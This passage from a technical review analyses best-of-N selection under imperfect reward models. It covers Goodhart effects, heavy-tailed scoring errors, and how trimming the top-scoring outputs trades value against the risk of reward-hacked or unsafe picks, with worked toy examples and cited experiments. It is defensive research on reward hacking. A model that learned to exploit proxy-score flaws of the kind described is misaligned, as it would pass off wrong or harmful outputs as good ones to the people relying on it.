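The simplest such difference is in the size of the errors. Gui and colleagues let the standard deviation of a normal error vary with true value, and show that at extreme scores Q approaches the true value at which the errors are largest. If the worst outputs have the largest errors, a long enough search returns the worst outputs. This happens even though Gaussian tails are thin. The log probability that an error with standard deviation σ reaches a very high score s is about −s²/(2σ²), while a difference in true value changes it only in proportion to s. At high enough scores the s² term dominates, so which outputs reach those scores depends only on σ.

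In the simulations, true values ran from −1.73 to 1.73 and averaged zero. When the score's errors were largest for the worst outputs, the true value of best-of-N's pick declined within 512 draws in four of six settings. In the worst case, it fell by 1.94 points and ended below that of a random choice. The score's rank accuracy was still 83% in one of the settings that failed, so the score was not obviously bad.

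Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every true value. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for outputs worth more than 1 or less than −1, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. An output that scores 4 is about 150 times as likely to be worth between −1 and 1, with a large positive error, as it is to be worth 4.

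In this example, Q climbs to about 0.9 at the 82nd percentile and drops to about 0.3 at the 98th. As scores keep rising, Q approaches one, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because among the outputs with noisy scores, a higher score still favours those whose true value is closest to 1. The example still supports their point, since independent errors with equally light tails would let the true value grow without limit.

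Value and error can also be correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the case where both are normal. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then each extra point of score adds

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

points of expected true value. This is positive whenever the true value varies more than the error, as they assume. Outside that assumption it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of true value. But the relation is a straight line either way. The highest scores are the best or the lowest are, and a designer in the second situation should reverse the ranking instead of trimming it.

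Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that, among outputs scoring above a threshold, the correlation between score and true value goes to zero as the threshold rises, even while the average true value of those outputs keeps increasing. A weak correlation among the top outputs is therefore not a reason to discard them.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, the true value is never negative and averages 1, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the true value is close to zero. Here the expected true value does fall at extreme scores. It falls to zero, its minimum, which could never happen if the error were independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasize that it falls faster as a function of the score when the error's tail is lighter. But a lighter tail also makes each high score rarer, so in the limit it makes no difference to a cut by percentile, and the top fraction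 p of outputs has an average true value of about p in every case.

### Two groups competing for the top

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow two normal distributions. The means determine which answer wins when there are few draws, and the standard deviations determine it when there are many. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, best-of-N first improves as N grows and then gets worse, until it nearly always returns an incorrect answer. If correct answers score lower on average but vary more, it gets worse first and improves later, and discarding the highest-scoring answers would remove the best ones.

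The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Setting this equal for the two groups gives the number of draws at which incorrect answers catch up:

n\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

The value of n\* is very sensitive to the difference in spread. When the means are one point apart, n\* is about 7 for standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, but about 3,000 for 1 and 1.25. Yano and colleagues offer n\* as a rough scale, not the exact best number of draws. The formula also ignores how common each group is. A second version corrects this by replacing n with the expected number of draws from each group.

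### A worked example

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, describe a toy problem that can be computed in full. A filter passes 40% of outputs. Of those that pass, 97.5% are safe, with a true value of 0.8, and 2.5% are unsafe, with a true value of 0.2. Scores are normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and 1 for unsafe ones.

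In the simulation, best-of-N returned an unsafe output 2.3% of the time at N = 1 (the exact figure is 2.5%) and 99.96% of the time at N = 8,192, when about 3,300 candidates passed the filter. The average true value fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the candidates that passed kept the unsafe rate near its original level at every N, so the ranking caused the failure.

Bayes' rule gives the unsafe share at each percentile of the outputs that pass:

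| Percentile by score | Unsafe share |
|---|---|
| 50th | 0.4% |
| 90th | 0.8% |
| 95th | 1.3% |
| 98th | 2.8% |
| 99th | 5.6% |
| 99.5th | 14% |
| 99.9th | over 99.9% |

The top 1% of passing outputs score above 1.294, and 34% of them are unsafe. The top 10% score above 1.059, and 4.9% of them are unsafe. Discarding the top 1% leaves the band from the 90th to the 99th percentile, which is 1.6% unsafe and therefore safer than a random draw. This removes 70% of the unsafe outputs in the top 10% and 7% of the safe ones. It also raises the average true value from 0.771 to 0.790. The increase is a ninth of the gap between the averages for the top 10% and the top 1%, as the formula requires.

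Other versions of the measure perform worse here. Always returning the output at the 99th percentile carries a 5.6% risk, which is higher than the risk from sampling from the untrimmed top 10%. In batches of 100 passing outputs, the highest-scoring output is unsafe about 29% of the time and the second-highest about 8%.

The toy problem favors trimming because all safe outputs are worth 0.8, so replacing a safe output that scores 1.4 with one that scores 0.9 loses no value. Cutting the top 5% lowers the risk to 1.0% but removes almost half of the safe outputs in the top 10%. In an application where better safe outputs tend to score higher, removing them would lower the quality of the results.

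It also tests the crossover formula. The simple version gives an n\* of 1.3 draws, and the version that accounts for the size of each group gives about 81 passing outputs. By direct calculation, best-of-81 is unsafe about a quarter of the time, and the rate reaches one half at around 220. The second estimate is too low because 81 outputs include only about two unsafe ones, and the approximation is inaccurate for so few. It puts the higher of two normal draws at 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, when the true average is 0.56. A designer would want to stop much sooner than 81, because the risk is lowest, at 1.4%, with two passing outputs and is back above 2.5% with five.

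Everything here depends on the difference in spread, as changing the standard deviations shows:

| Standard deviation, safe | Standard deviation, unsafe | Top 1% unsafe | Top 10% unsafe | 90th–99th band unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 34% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.1% | 1.1% | 0.76% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 in 7.6 million | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 365,000 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.44% | 0.77% | 0.80% |

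When errors are the same size for safe and unsafe outputs, whether small or large, the top 1% is the safest part of the top 10%. Trimming it then discards almost only safe outputs and slightly raises the risk. If the errors for safe outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, trimming starts to help once the standard deviation for unsafe outputs exceeds about 0.31. At that point, though, fewer than one in a thousand of the top 10% are unsafe.

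### If the designer knows the errors

Someone who knew all these distributions wouldn't need a band, because they could compute the expected true value at every score and return the output with the highest one. Choosing randomly within a band gains nothing, since it gives the average of Q over that band, which can't exceed Q's maximum. The expected values are also not subject to the optimizer's curse. In the toy problem, the best choice is an output that scores 0.825, at about the 55th percentile, where only 0.4% of outputs are unsafe. Trimming the top 1% is a crude approximation to choosing by expected true value.

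The argument only works if the distributions are right, though, and designers have the least data to check them at the highest scores. Suppose the designer of the toy system believes that the unsafe outputs' scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, when it is really 1. Using the same calculation, the designer would now choose a score of 1.28, close to the 99th percentile, and expect the output to be unsafe about 1 time in 2,000. It would really be unsafe 1 time in 20. Choosing at random from the 90th to the 99th percentile requires no calculation and gives an unsafe output only 1 time in 60.

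Goodhart's law applies again here, because the calculated expected value is itself a proxy, and choosing the output that maximizes it selects for mistakes in the calculation. A designer who is unsure of the standard deviation could average over several possible values. That yields another single best percentile, based on new assumptions that might be wrong. Averaging probably still helps, because a designer who gives even modest weight to a large standard deviation will avoid the extreme top. But it doesn't restore the guarantee that the Bayesian argument seemed to offer, so it seems sensible to add some randomness or leave a margin below the calculated optimum.

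The dip in Q, the average true value at a given score percentile, can also come before the highest scores. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution and the score measures them with an error whose standard deviation is 0.3. Suppose also that one output in five, regardless of its true value, exploits a scoring flaw that adds three points. Q rises to 0.85 at the 73rd percentile, where nearly all the outputs are without the bonus. It then falls to 0.08 at the 87th, among mediocre outputs with the bonus, and climbs to about 1.6 at the 99th, where an output needs both the bonus and a high true value. Discarding the top 1% lowers the average true value of the top 10% from 0.81 to 0.68. The slice worth discarding runs from roughly the 81st to the 94th percentile, and several flaws of different sizes could produce several such slices.

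## How precisely the cut can be placed

The calculations so far mostly assumed that the designer knows where the 99th percentile lies. In practice, the designer has to estimate it from a limited number of draws, and an error in the estimate can let through some outputs the cut was meant to remove.

### Dropping the best few of a batch

When a system drops the best k of n draws and returns the next one, the returned output lies at percentile u only if k of the other draws lie above u and the remaining n − k − 1 below it. Each draw lies above u with probability 1 − u and below it with probability u, and there are n!/[k!(n − k − 1)!] ways of deciding which draw does what. The density of the returned percentile is therefore

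f(u) = n!/[k!(n − k − 1)!] · u^(n−k−1) · (1 − u)^k,

which is a Beta distribution with parameters n − k and k + 1. Its mean is (n − k)/(n + 1).

The returned output still comes from the true top 1% whenever at least k + 1 of the n draws do. For n = 100 and k = 1, that probability is one minus the chance of no such draws and the chance of exactly one:

1 − 0.99^100 − 100 · 0.01 · 0.99^99 = 1 − 0.366 − 0.370 = 0.264.

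Dropping more candidates lowers it quickly. The last column of the table uses the invented example from the start, in which 12 of the top 100 outputs and 3 of the next 900 were dangerous.

| Dropped from each batch of 100 | Average percentile returned | Chance of returning a top-1% output | Dangerous picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 63% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 98.0 | 26% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 97.0 | 7.9% | 1.3% |
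| 3 | 96.0 | 1.8% | 0.55% |
| 4 | 95.0 | 0.34% | 0.37% |

A designer who wants the effect of a clean 1% cut from batches of 100 has to drop three or four candidates rather than one. With larger batches, the designer can drop a smaller share. Keeping the chance of a top-1% output below 5% means dropping 3 of 100, 15 of 1,000, or about 117 of 10,000. Dropping exactly 1% is never enough, whatever the batch size. With 10 dropped from 1,000, the best remaining candidate is still in the top 1% about 42% of the time, though usually only just above the cutoff.

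All this assumes that no two candidates have the same score. In *Poolwise*, a study of how reward models select data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had two Claude models rate responses from 0 to 4 and averaged ten ratings for each response. Even so, 27% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied under one model and 36% under the other. When the top scores tie, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines which outputs the system drops.

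### Calibrating the cut in advance

A designer can instead draw 1,000 outputs once, note the tenth-highest score, and discard everything at or above it from then on. By the same formula, the true share of outputs above that score averages 1%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points and a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 1.7%. In general, a cut at the top δ set from n draws has a relative error of about 1/√(nδ), so reducing the error to 10% takes 100/δ draws, or 10,000 for the top 1%. Unlike a batch rule, whose error varies from batch to batch, a calibrated cut repeats the same error on every query until someone recalibrates it.

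How much calibration error matters depends on what the system does below the cut. In the toy problem of Wachi and colleagues, a random pick between the 90th and 99th percentiles was unsafe 1.6% of the time. If the cut actually falls at the 98.3rd percentile, the risk is 1.4%, and at the 99.5th it is 2.0%, which is tolerable. But if the system always returns the output exactly at the cut, the risk ranges from 3.3% to 14% over the same interval. Calibration error would also do more harm if danger started abruptly at some score, as in the simplest model of extremal Goodhart.

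Finding out whether the dangerous outputs are above the cut is harder than placing the cut. A failure with probability p shows up at least once in n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This reaches 95% at n ≈ 3/p, so a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a 1-in-10,000 failure requires about 30,000 draws. One case gives almost no information about how such failures are spread over the ranking.

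Scoring usually takes much less work than checking, though, which helps. In the invented example, 12% of the top slice is dangerous, so a designer could score 2,400 outputs, check only the top 24, and have a 95% chance of finding a dangerous one. Showing that the band below is clean takes more work. Only 0.33% of its outputs are dangerous, so the designer would need to check about 900 of them for the same chance of finding one.

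For language models, importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often rare harmful answers occur. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a model less safe by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample from the altered model, where harmful answers are common, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. This method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and on their benchmarks it matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

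In principle, the same weights could be used to estimate the share of the harm that lies above a cut, which is the quantity s in the worst-case bound. But the method requires access to the model's internals, an automatic judge of harm, and an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure, the estimate will probably miss it.

### One percentage for every prompt

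A rank cut discards the same share of outputs for every prompt. Suppose one prompt has no dangerous outputs, and for another the top 5% by score are all dangerous. Discarding the top 1% removes the first prompt's best outputs without any gain in safety. For the second prompt, a random pick between the 90th and 99th percentiles is still dangerous 44% of the time, and the second-highest-scoring output in a batch of 100 is dangerous 96% of the time.

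Differences of this size do occur. Angell and colleagues sent five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around their training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer, choosing the most likely word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. For some requests, harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more samples, and harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

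The exact percentages depend on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Whatever the judge's error rate, no single δ is likely to suit every prompt.

The obvious alternative is a fixed score threshold, which discards many outputs for one prompt and none for another. This works if danger starts at about the same score everywhere. Reward models give little reason to expect that, because of how developers usually train them. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

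1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r is the score. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, only the difference matters. A model could add five points to every answer about cooking and fit the preference data exactly as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons and not as an absolute measuring device.

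A rank cut within each prompt is immune to such shifts. It's also immune to any stretching of the scale that keeps the order.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether a threshold set on one dataset keeps the same share of responses on another. They set one to keep the top 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer dataset. For five of six reward models, it kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on a second dataset, HelpSteer2. If scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both datasets, a shift of that size would make a threshold meant to discard the top 1% discard about 3% to 6%. Some of the shift may reflect real differences between the datasets, such as where the responses came from and how people rated them.

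When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score to remove the shifts, selection got worse for all six models. They calculated each average from twelve separately generated responses. Before the subtraction, the selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for random selection. The subtraction lowered the average by 0.07 to 0.33 points, which was sometimes most of the gain over random selection. Some prompts get better answers than others, and the scores partly reflect this difference, which the subtraction removes.

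The models' scores also exaggerate the differences between prompts. On HelpSteer, about 26% of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts, compared with 45% to 65% of the variation in the models' scores. On HelpSteer2, the share is about zero for human ratings and 34% to 64% for the six models' scores. A threshold on the HelpSteer2 scores would mostly sort prompts, with little relation to how good their answers are.

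Training can reduce the problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical small reward models with and without a term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average human rating. With the term, the responses selected across prompts were about 0.1 points better. The models without it were slightly more accurate at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3% at the larger size), so anyone choosing by the usual accuracy benchmarks would have picked the wrong model for setting a threshold. But these experiments measured how helpful the kept high-scoring responses were, so a threshold for discarding dangerous ones would need its own test. Conformal methods use labelled examples to set such a threshold to meet a stated error rate.

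### Beyond the last draw

More calibration data lets a designer check more of the top scores, but never all of them. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of outputs can rule out best-of-N getting worse at some larger N. They take any value curve and change it only in the top δ, so that outputs there are worth no more than average. If δ is small enough, best-of-N hardly changes for any N up to the pool size, but a long enough search ends up in the altered region and does no better than a random pick.

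For a pool of 512, altering only about the top 0.002% of outputs keeps the change within 1% of the range of possible values. Such an alteration could arise if a tiny fraction of outputs had heavy-tailed scoring errors. Halving that fraction doubles the number of draws before the fault shows but does not remove it. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising best-of-N curve beyond the size of the pool.

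The theorem counts less against trimming than it may seem to. A system that never searches further than the designer tested has nearly the same average value as in the test. The remaining risk is a rare disaster over many queries. Suppose the top 0.001% of outputs are dangerous for every prompt. Best-of-100 returns a dangerous output about once in 1,000 queries. If the system returns the runner-up instead, the output is dangerous only when the batch contains at least two dangerous candidates, which happens about once in two million queries. So dropping one candidate is a very good way to avoid a region too small to test, though it is a poor way to remove the whole top 1%. This seems to be the best argument for the batch rule. But it depends on the region being small for every prompt, and the runner-up gave hardly any protection on the prompt with 5% dangerous outputs.

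A designer might hope to learn about the untested region from the shape of the scores leading up to it. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, do this separately for each prompt with the Hill estimator, a standard tool from the statistics of extremes. They scale scores to run from 0 to 1, sort them from the highest down, and compute

κ = (1/K) Σ log[(1 − r_(K+1))/(1 − r_(i))],

where the sum runs over the K highest scores r_(1) to r_(K), and r_(K+1) is the next one down. If the top four scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92 and the fifth is 0.84, then κ is 1.73. If they are 0.60, 0.59, 0.58 and 0.57 and the fifth is 0.56, κ is 0.06. A high κ means that many scores crowd near the maximum, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail. (This is a different use of the term from the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier.) Their method then favours high scores less strongly, although it never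 ranks a higher score below a lower one.

The estimate's main advantage is that it needs no labels, but it is noisy. Its standard error is roughly κ/√K, and Hsu and colleagues set K to about √N, so the relative error is about 32% with 100 draws and 18% with 1,024. They warn that the estimate becomes unreliable below 50 draws and when the scores form several clusters. One would expect such clusters if safe and dangerous outputs have different score distributions.

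The result also depends on the assumed maximum score. Doubling the maximum in the example above halves all five scores and reduces κ from 1.73 to 0.11. Hsu and colleagues compare each prompt's κ with the median κ across prompts, which should partly offset such a change.

A bigger limitation is that κ measures how the scores are spread, not whether they are right. Two reward models could produce the same scores for a prompt, and therefore the same κ, even if one ranked the best answers highest and the other ranked the most dangerous highest. Gui and colleagues tested whether a related measure of score spread could predict where limiting the search would help, using 65 combinations of task and reward model. It scored 0.355 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a statistic based on whether the top-ranked answers were correct scored 0.983. The 0.355 is uncertain because few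 cases benefited from a limit, but it doesn't support placing a cut by score spread alone.

Tail methods do better when they start from labelled failures. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting how fast high scores become rarer among the bad outputs alone, which shows how the errors behave within the range of the data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses measured risks on 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst risk among 10,000 to 90,000 later ones. A fit based on extreme value theory had an average log error of about 2.0 with 100 test queries and 1.3 with 1,000, while the error of a log-normal fit stayed at about 2.3 to 2.4. Extrapolation can be useful, but an error of 1.3 means the prediction is off by a factor of nearly four if the logarithms are natural, and more if they are base 10.

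### Retraining on what passed the cut

Developers sometimes train a generator on the outputs that a selection rule picked, so that it produces good outputs without the search. Hsu and colleagues list several methods that do this with best-of-N. If a developer did it with a trimmed quantilizer, the base distribution would change and the old percentiles would no longer apply. The argument below is based on arithmetic, not experimental results.

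Suppose first that the retrained model reproduces the band from the 90th to the 99th percentile exactly. Applying the same rule again selects outputs between the 98.1st and 98.9th percentiles of the original distribution. Each further round shrinks the band to 9% of its previous width, and it closes in on a point at about the 98.9th percentile. The worst-case factor relative to the original model grows from 11 after one round to 123 after two and 1,372 after three. With more rounds, the rule gets closer to always choosing a fixed percentile, which has no guarantee.

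A real model would more likely generalize and produce some outputs that score higher than anything in its training data. Suppose the original and new scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, but the new scores are centred on the average of the band. A quarter of the new outputs would then score above the old cutoff. If the developer recomputes the 99th percentile on the new model, the cutoff rises to a score that only 1 in 29,000 of the original outputs exceeded. The rule still discards 1% of outputs, but it now keeps nearly all of those that the original cutoff would have excluded.

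Keeping the old cutoff score avoids this if the score still means the same thing, which is also doubtful. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) assumes that a reward model is accurate on the generator's typical outputs, because developers train it on those. Retraining the generator changes which outputs are typical. Gui and colleagues found that the risk of a downturn depends on the pairing of generator and reward model, so test results from the old generator may not apply to the new one.

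It is not yet known how large these effects are in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on data selected with and without the prompt averages subtracted, and their preliminary comparison detected no difference between the resulting models. Until someone tracks a generator through several rounds of filtering and retraining, a developer who retrains on filtered outputs should draw and check a new calibration sample each time, and record how many new outputs exceed the original cutoff.

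## Experiments with reward models and best-of-N

Many experiments on over-optimized scores follow the design that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced human judgement with a fixed "gold" reward model, because having people judge thousands of answers to every prompt is impractical. They then trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, used a proxy to pick the best of N answers, and measured that answer's gold score. As N grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

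Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, repeated the design with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Their proxies were tiny models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, in some runs with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between people. Some proxies produced the same rise and fall. The pattern also appears when answers are checked against facts rather than scored by another model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used grade-school mathematics problems and an open reward model, and found that best-of-N first gained accuracy and then lost it.

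Both groups also tested remedies, as did Gui and colleagues and Yano and colleagues. None of these remedies discards the highest-scoring answers and chooses from those below, so how well trimming works on real reward models has to be inferred from the studies' other measurements.

The inference is fairly direct for the version that drops the winner of a batch and returns the runner-up. As shown earlier, this gains N times whatever accuracy the Nth draw lost. Dividing by N and adding up over a stretch of the curve from N₁ to N₂ draws gives

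average gain = (V(N₁) − V(N₂)) / (1/(N₁+1) + … + 1/N₂),

where V is the accuracy of best-of-N and the average counts each doubling of N about equally. For large N the denominator is close to ln(N₂/N₁). If accuracy is rising, the "gain" is negative and the runner-up is worse than the winner. All the figures for trimming that follow are inferences of this kind, not measurements.

### Sixty-five pairings of task and reward model

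Gui and colleagues audited 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers: mathematics, graduate-level science questions, a multi-subject exam, Python programming and instruction following. A public benchmark supplied about 500 prompts per task and 32 responses per prompt. The responses came from four language models released in 2024, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

In 59 of the 65 pairings, the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt were correct at least as often as the full set of 32. In the other six, all on the Python task, the top four were correct less often.

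Of the six reward models, only Eurus-7B met the strict definition of a downturn, in which accuracy first rises with N and then falls by more than chance would explain. Its accuracy was highest with two draws and 5.9 points lower with 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B lowered accuracy from the second draw on. For Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B, the gain from a smaller N was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

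| Reward model (Python task) | Rank accuracy | Top four minus average, in points | Best N | Points lost by N = 32 | Inferred gain from returning the runner-up, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 | 5.4 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 | 5.6 |
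| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 | 2.5 |

Trimming is meant for a score that is useful over most of its range and misleading at the top, but these six scores were hardly useful anywhere. Four of them had a rank accuracy below 50%, which means they were worse than guessing at placing a correct response above an incorrect one. Even for Eurus-7B, the peak at two draws implies that value starts to fall at roughly the 67th percentile of scores. Cutting the top 1% would leave nearly all of that decline in place.

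Discarding more of the top responses changes the results little. If the system discarded the top four and picked at random from the other 28, the formula for the gain from trimming implies that accuracy would exceed that of a random pick from all 32 by a seventh of the shortfall in the top four. That is 2.2 points for Starling-7B and 0.2 for Eurus-7B. Starling-7B would gain 18.7 points over best-of-32, but 16.5 of those would come from picking at random instead of by score.

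The cause of the failures in code is not settled. The wrong programs that reached the top were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more likely to parse, define the required function and include a description of it. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or assertions. These differences are consistent with the reward models rewarding tidy presentation rather than correctness, but Gui and colleagues offer them only as a description, not an explanation. The six reward models also scored the same pool of programs, so their failures are not independent.

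The results also depended on the generator. Eurus-7B's top four programs were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. For the other five pairings, the difference also changed sign from one generator to another.

To check that the audit could detect failures outside code, it included a crude scorer that rewards length. The four responses that scorer ranked highest did worse than average on all five tasks. The audit's results depend slightly on how many top responses are counted. With the top two instead of four, one pairing on the science questions also turned negative, and with the top eight, Eurus-7B turned very slightly positive.

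The pool size is the more serious limit on what the audit shows about trimming. The best of 32 responses lies on average at the 97th percentile, so the audit provides little evidence about faults confined to the top 1%. It also measures correctness, and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is not a dangerous output. A harmful answer that appeared once in 10,000 responses would hardly change any of these averages.

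### One reward model with and without the question

A second experiment by Gui and colleagues examines outputs further up the ranking. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. Several reward models then scored the same answers under different conditions, so any change in the value curve came from the scoring.

When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored each answer together with its question, the top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 5.4 points more often than average. When it scored the answer alone, the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, and best-of-N accuracy peaked at four draws, then fell 6.0 points by 256 draws (interval 3.2 to 8.8).

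Trimming would have helped only slightly in the answer-only condition. Returning the second-highest-scoring output would have gained about 1.5 points on average between four and 256 draws, while stopping at four draws would have avoided the entire six-point loss. Value peaked at about the 75th percentile, so a system that discarded the top 1% would still have chosen outputs from the range where value was falling.

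With the question present, the curve seems to turn downward at about the 98.6th percentile, close to where a top-1% cut would start. But accuracy fell by only 0.5 points between 64 and 256 draws, which is too small to distinguish from zero (the interval runs from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 2.2). Returning the runner-up would have raised accuracy by about 0.4 points, or by at most about 1.6 if the true loss were 2.2.

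Two further conditions suggest that the missing question did not cause the failure. When the researchers replaced the question with a fixed placeholder but kept the usual chat format, the top 1% were 4.9 points better than average. When they attached the wrong question to every answer, the top 1% were still 2.3 points better. The change of format may have upset the scores instead, because in the failing condition the researchers had presented the answer as if it were a user's message.

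The highest-scoring answers in that condition were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were less likely to give a final answer in the required form. This was therefore not the usual bias towards longer answers. Another reward model, Skywork's Qwen3-4B, ranked bare answers well, and its top 1% were 10.1 points better than average.

This was the only statistically supported downturn in the 16 conditions, which combined two sets of mathematics problems, four reward models and the two original formats. No reward model showed a downturn when it saw both question and answer. Changing how software passes text to the scorer can evidently turn a case where trimming has nothing to remove into one where the highest-scoring outputs are worse than average.

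### Stopping before the fall

Yano and colleagues searched much further, using 10,000 existing responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, mostly in mathematics and competitive programming. Six reward models scored the responses.

Their remedy, which needs no labels, is to stop drawing answers once further draws look harmful. After each draw, the method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the problem's scores so far. It treats the distribution with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones. If the lower distribution has the larger spread, the method computes n\*, the number of draws at which incorrect answers should catch up with correct ones among the highest scores, and stops if it has already drawn that many. It never stops before 32 draws, because the formula is unreliable for small numbers of draws.

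The results below are for a planned budget of 8,192 draws. "Falling" cases are those where more draws led to reward hacking.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all cases: no stopping | Early stopping | Accuracy, falling cases: no stopping | Early stopping | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
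| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

Early stopping saved between a fifth and a third of the draws and barely reduced overall accuracy. It helped modestly in the falling cases. Under the smallest reward model, accuracy in those cases was 15.8% at 32 draws, so early stopping prevented only about a third of the loss.

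The effect of trimming can be estimated from the same curves. Over the last doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192 draws, accuracy across all cases was still rising slightly under each of these four reward models, so returning the runner-up would have lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Between 32 and 64 draws, it would have lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points. In the falling cases alone, returning the runner-up would have raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points over the last doubling, more than early stopping did at the full budget.

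That last figure overstates the benefit of trimming. The falling cases are included because their highest-scoring answers turned out to be wrong, so the next answer down will almost certainly do better. A designer who could identify these cases in advance would trim only there, but a system that trims everywhere has to accept the small overall loss. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much worse a highly ranked wrong answer is than an ordinary wrong answer, and in mathematics it is no worse.

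In 71% of problem instances, correct answers had the higher average score but incorrect answers had the larger variance. If scores are normally distributed, this combination eventually makes best-of-N accuracy fall as N grows. Yet in these curves, overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 draws. This may be partly because the scores are skewed. On grade-school problems, the scores of incorrect answers stretched further down than up under all six reward models. Variance on the low side doesn't help a wrong answer reach the top, so a formula based on variance will tend to predict the fall too early.

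The method's other weakness is that it can misidentify which group of answers is correct. If incorrect answers score higher on average but correct ones have the larger spread, the method stops when more draws would have helped. Yano and colleagues found this in 1.4% of instances. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the two groups' mean scores reduced this to 0.4%, while still covering most of the cases where stopping is useful.

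They also compared the method with an earlier stopping rule by Kalayci and colleagues. At an average of 1,024 draws per problem, their method reached 33.9% accuracy, while the versions of the older rule that used as many draws reached 31.5% to 32.2%. At 32 to 64 draws, the older rule did as well or slightly better.

### Caps, soft selection and HedgeTune

Capping N is the simplest remedy with a measured gain. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to decide, for each pairing, whether the top four responses were worse than average and, if so, which N was best. They then tested that N on the other half. The cap improved on best-of-32 by 0.85 points over all 65 pairings and by 9.2 points over the six failing ones. It requires labelled answers but saves computation. In four of the six failing pairings, however, the best N was one, which means not using the reward model at all.

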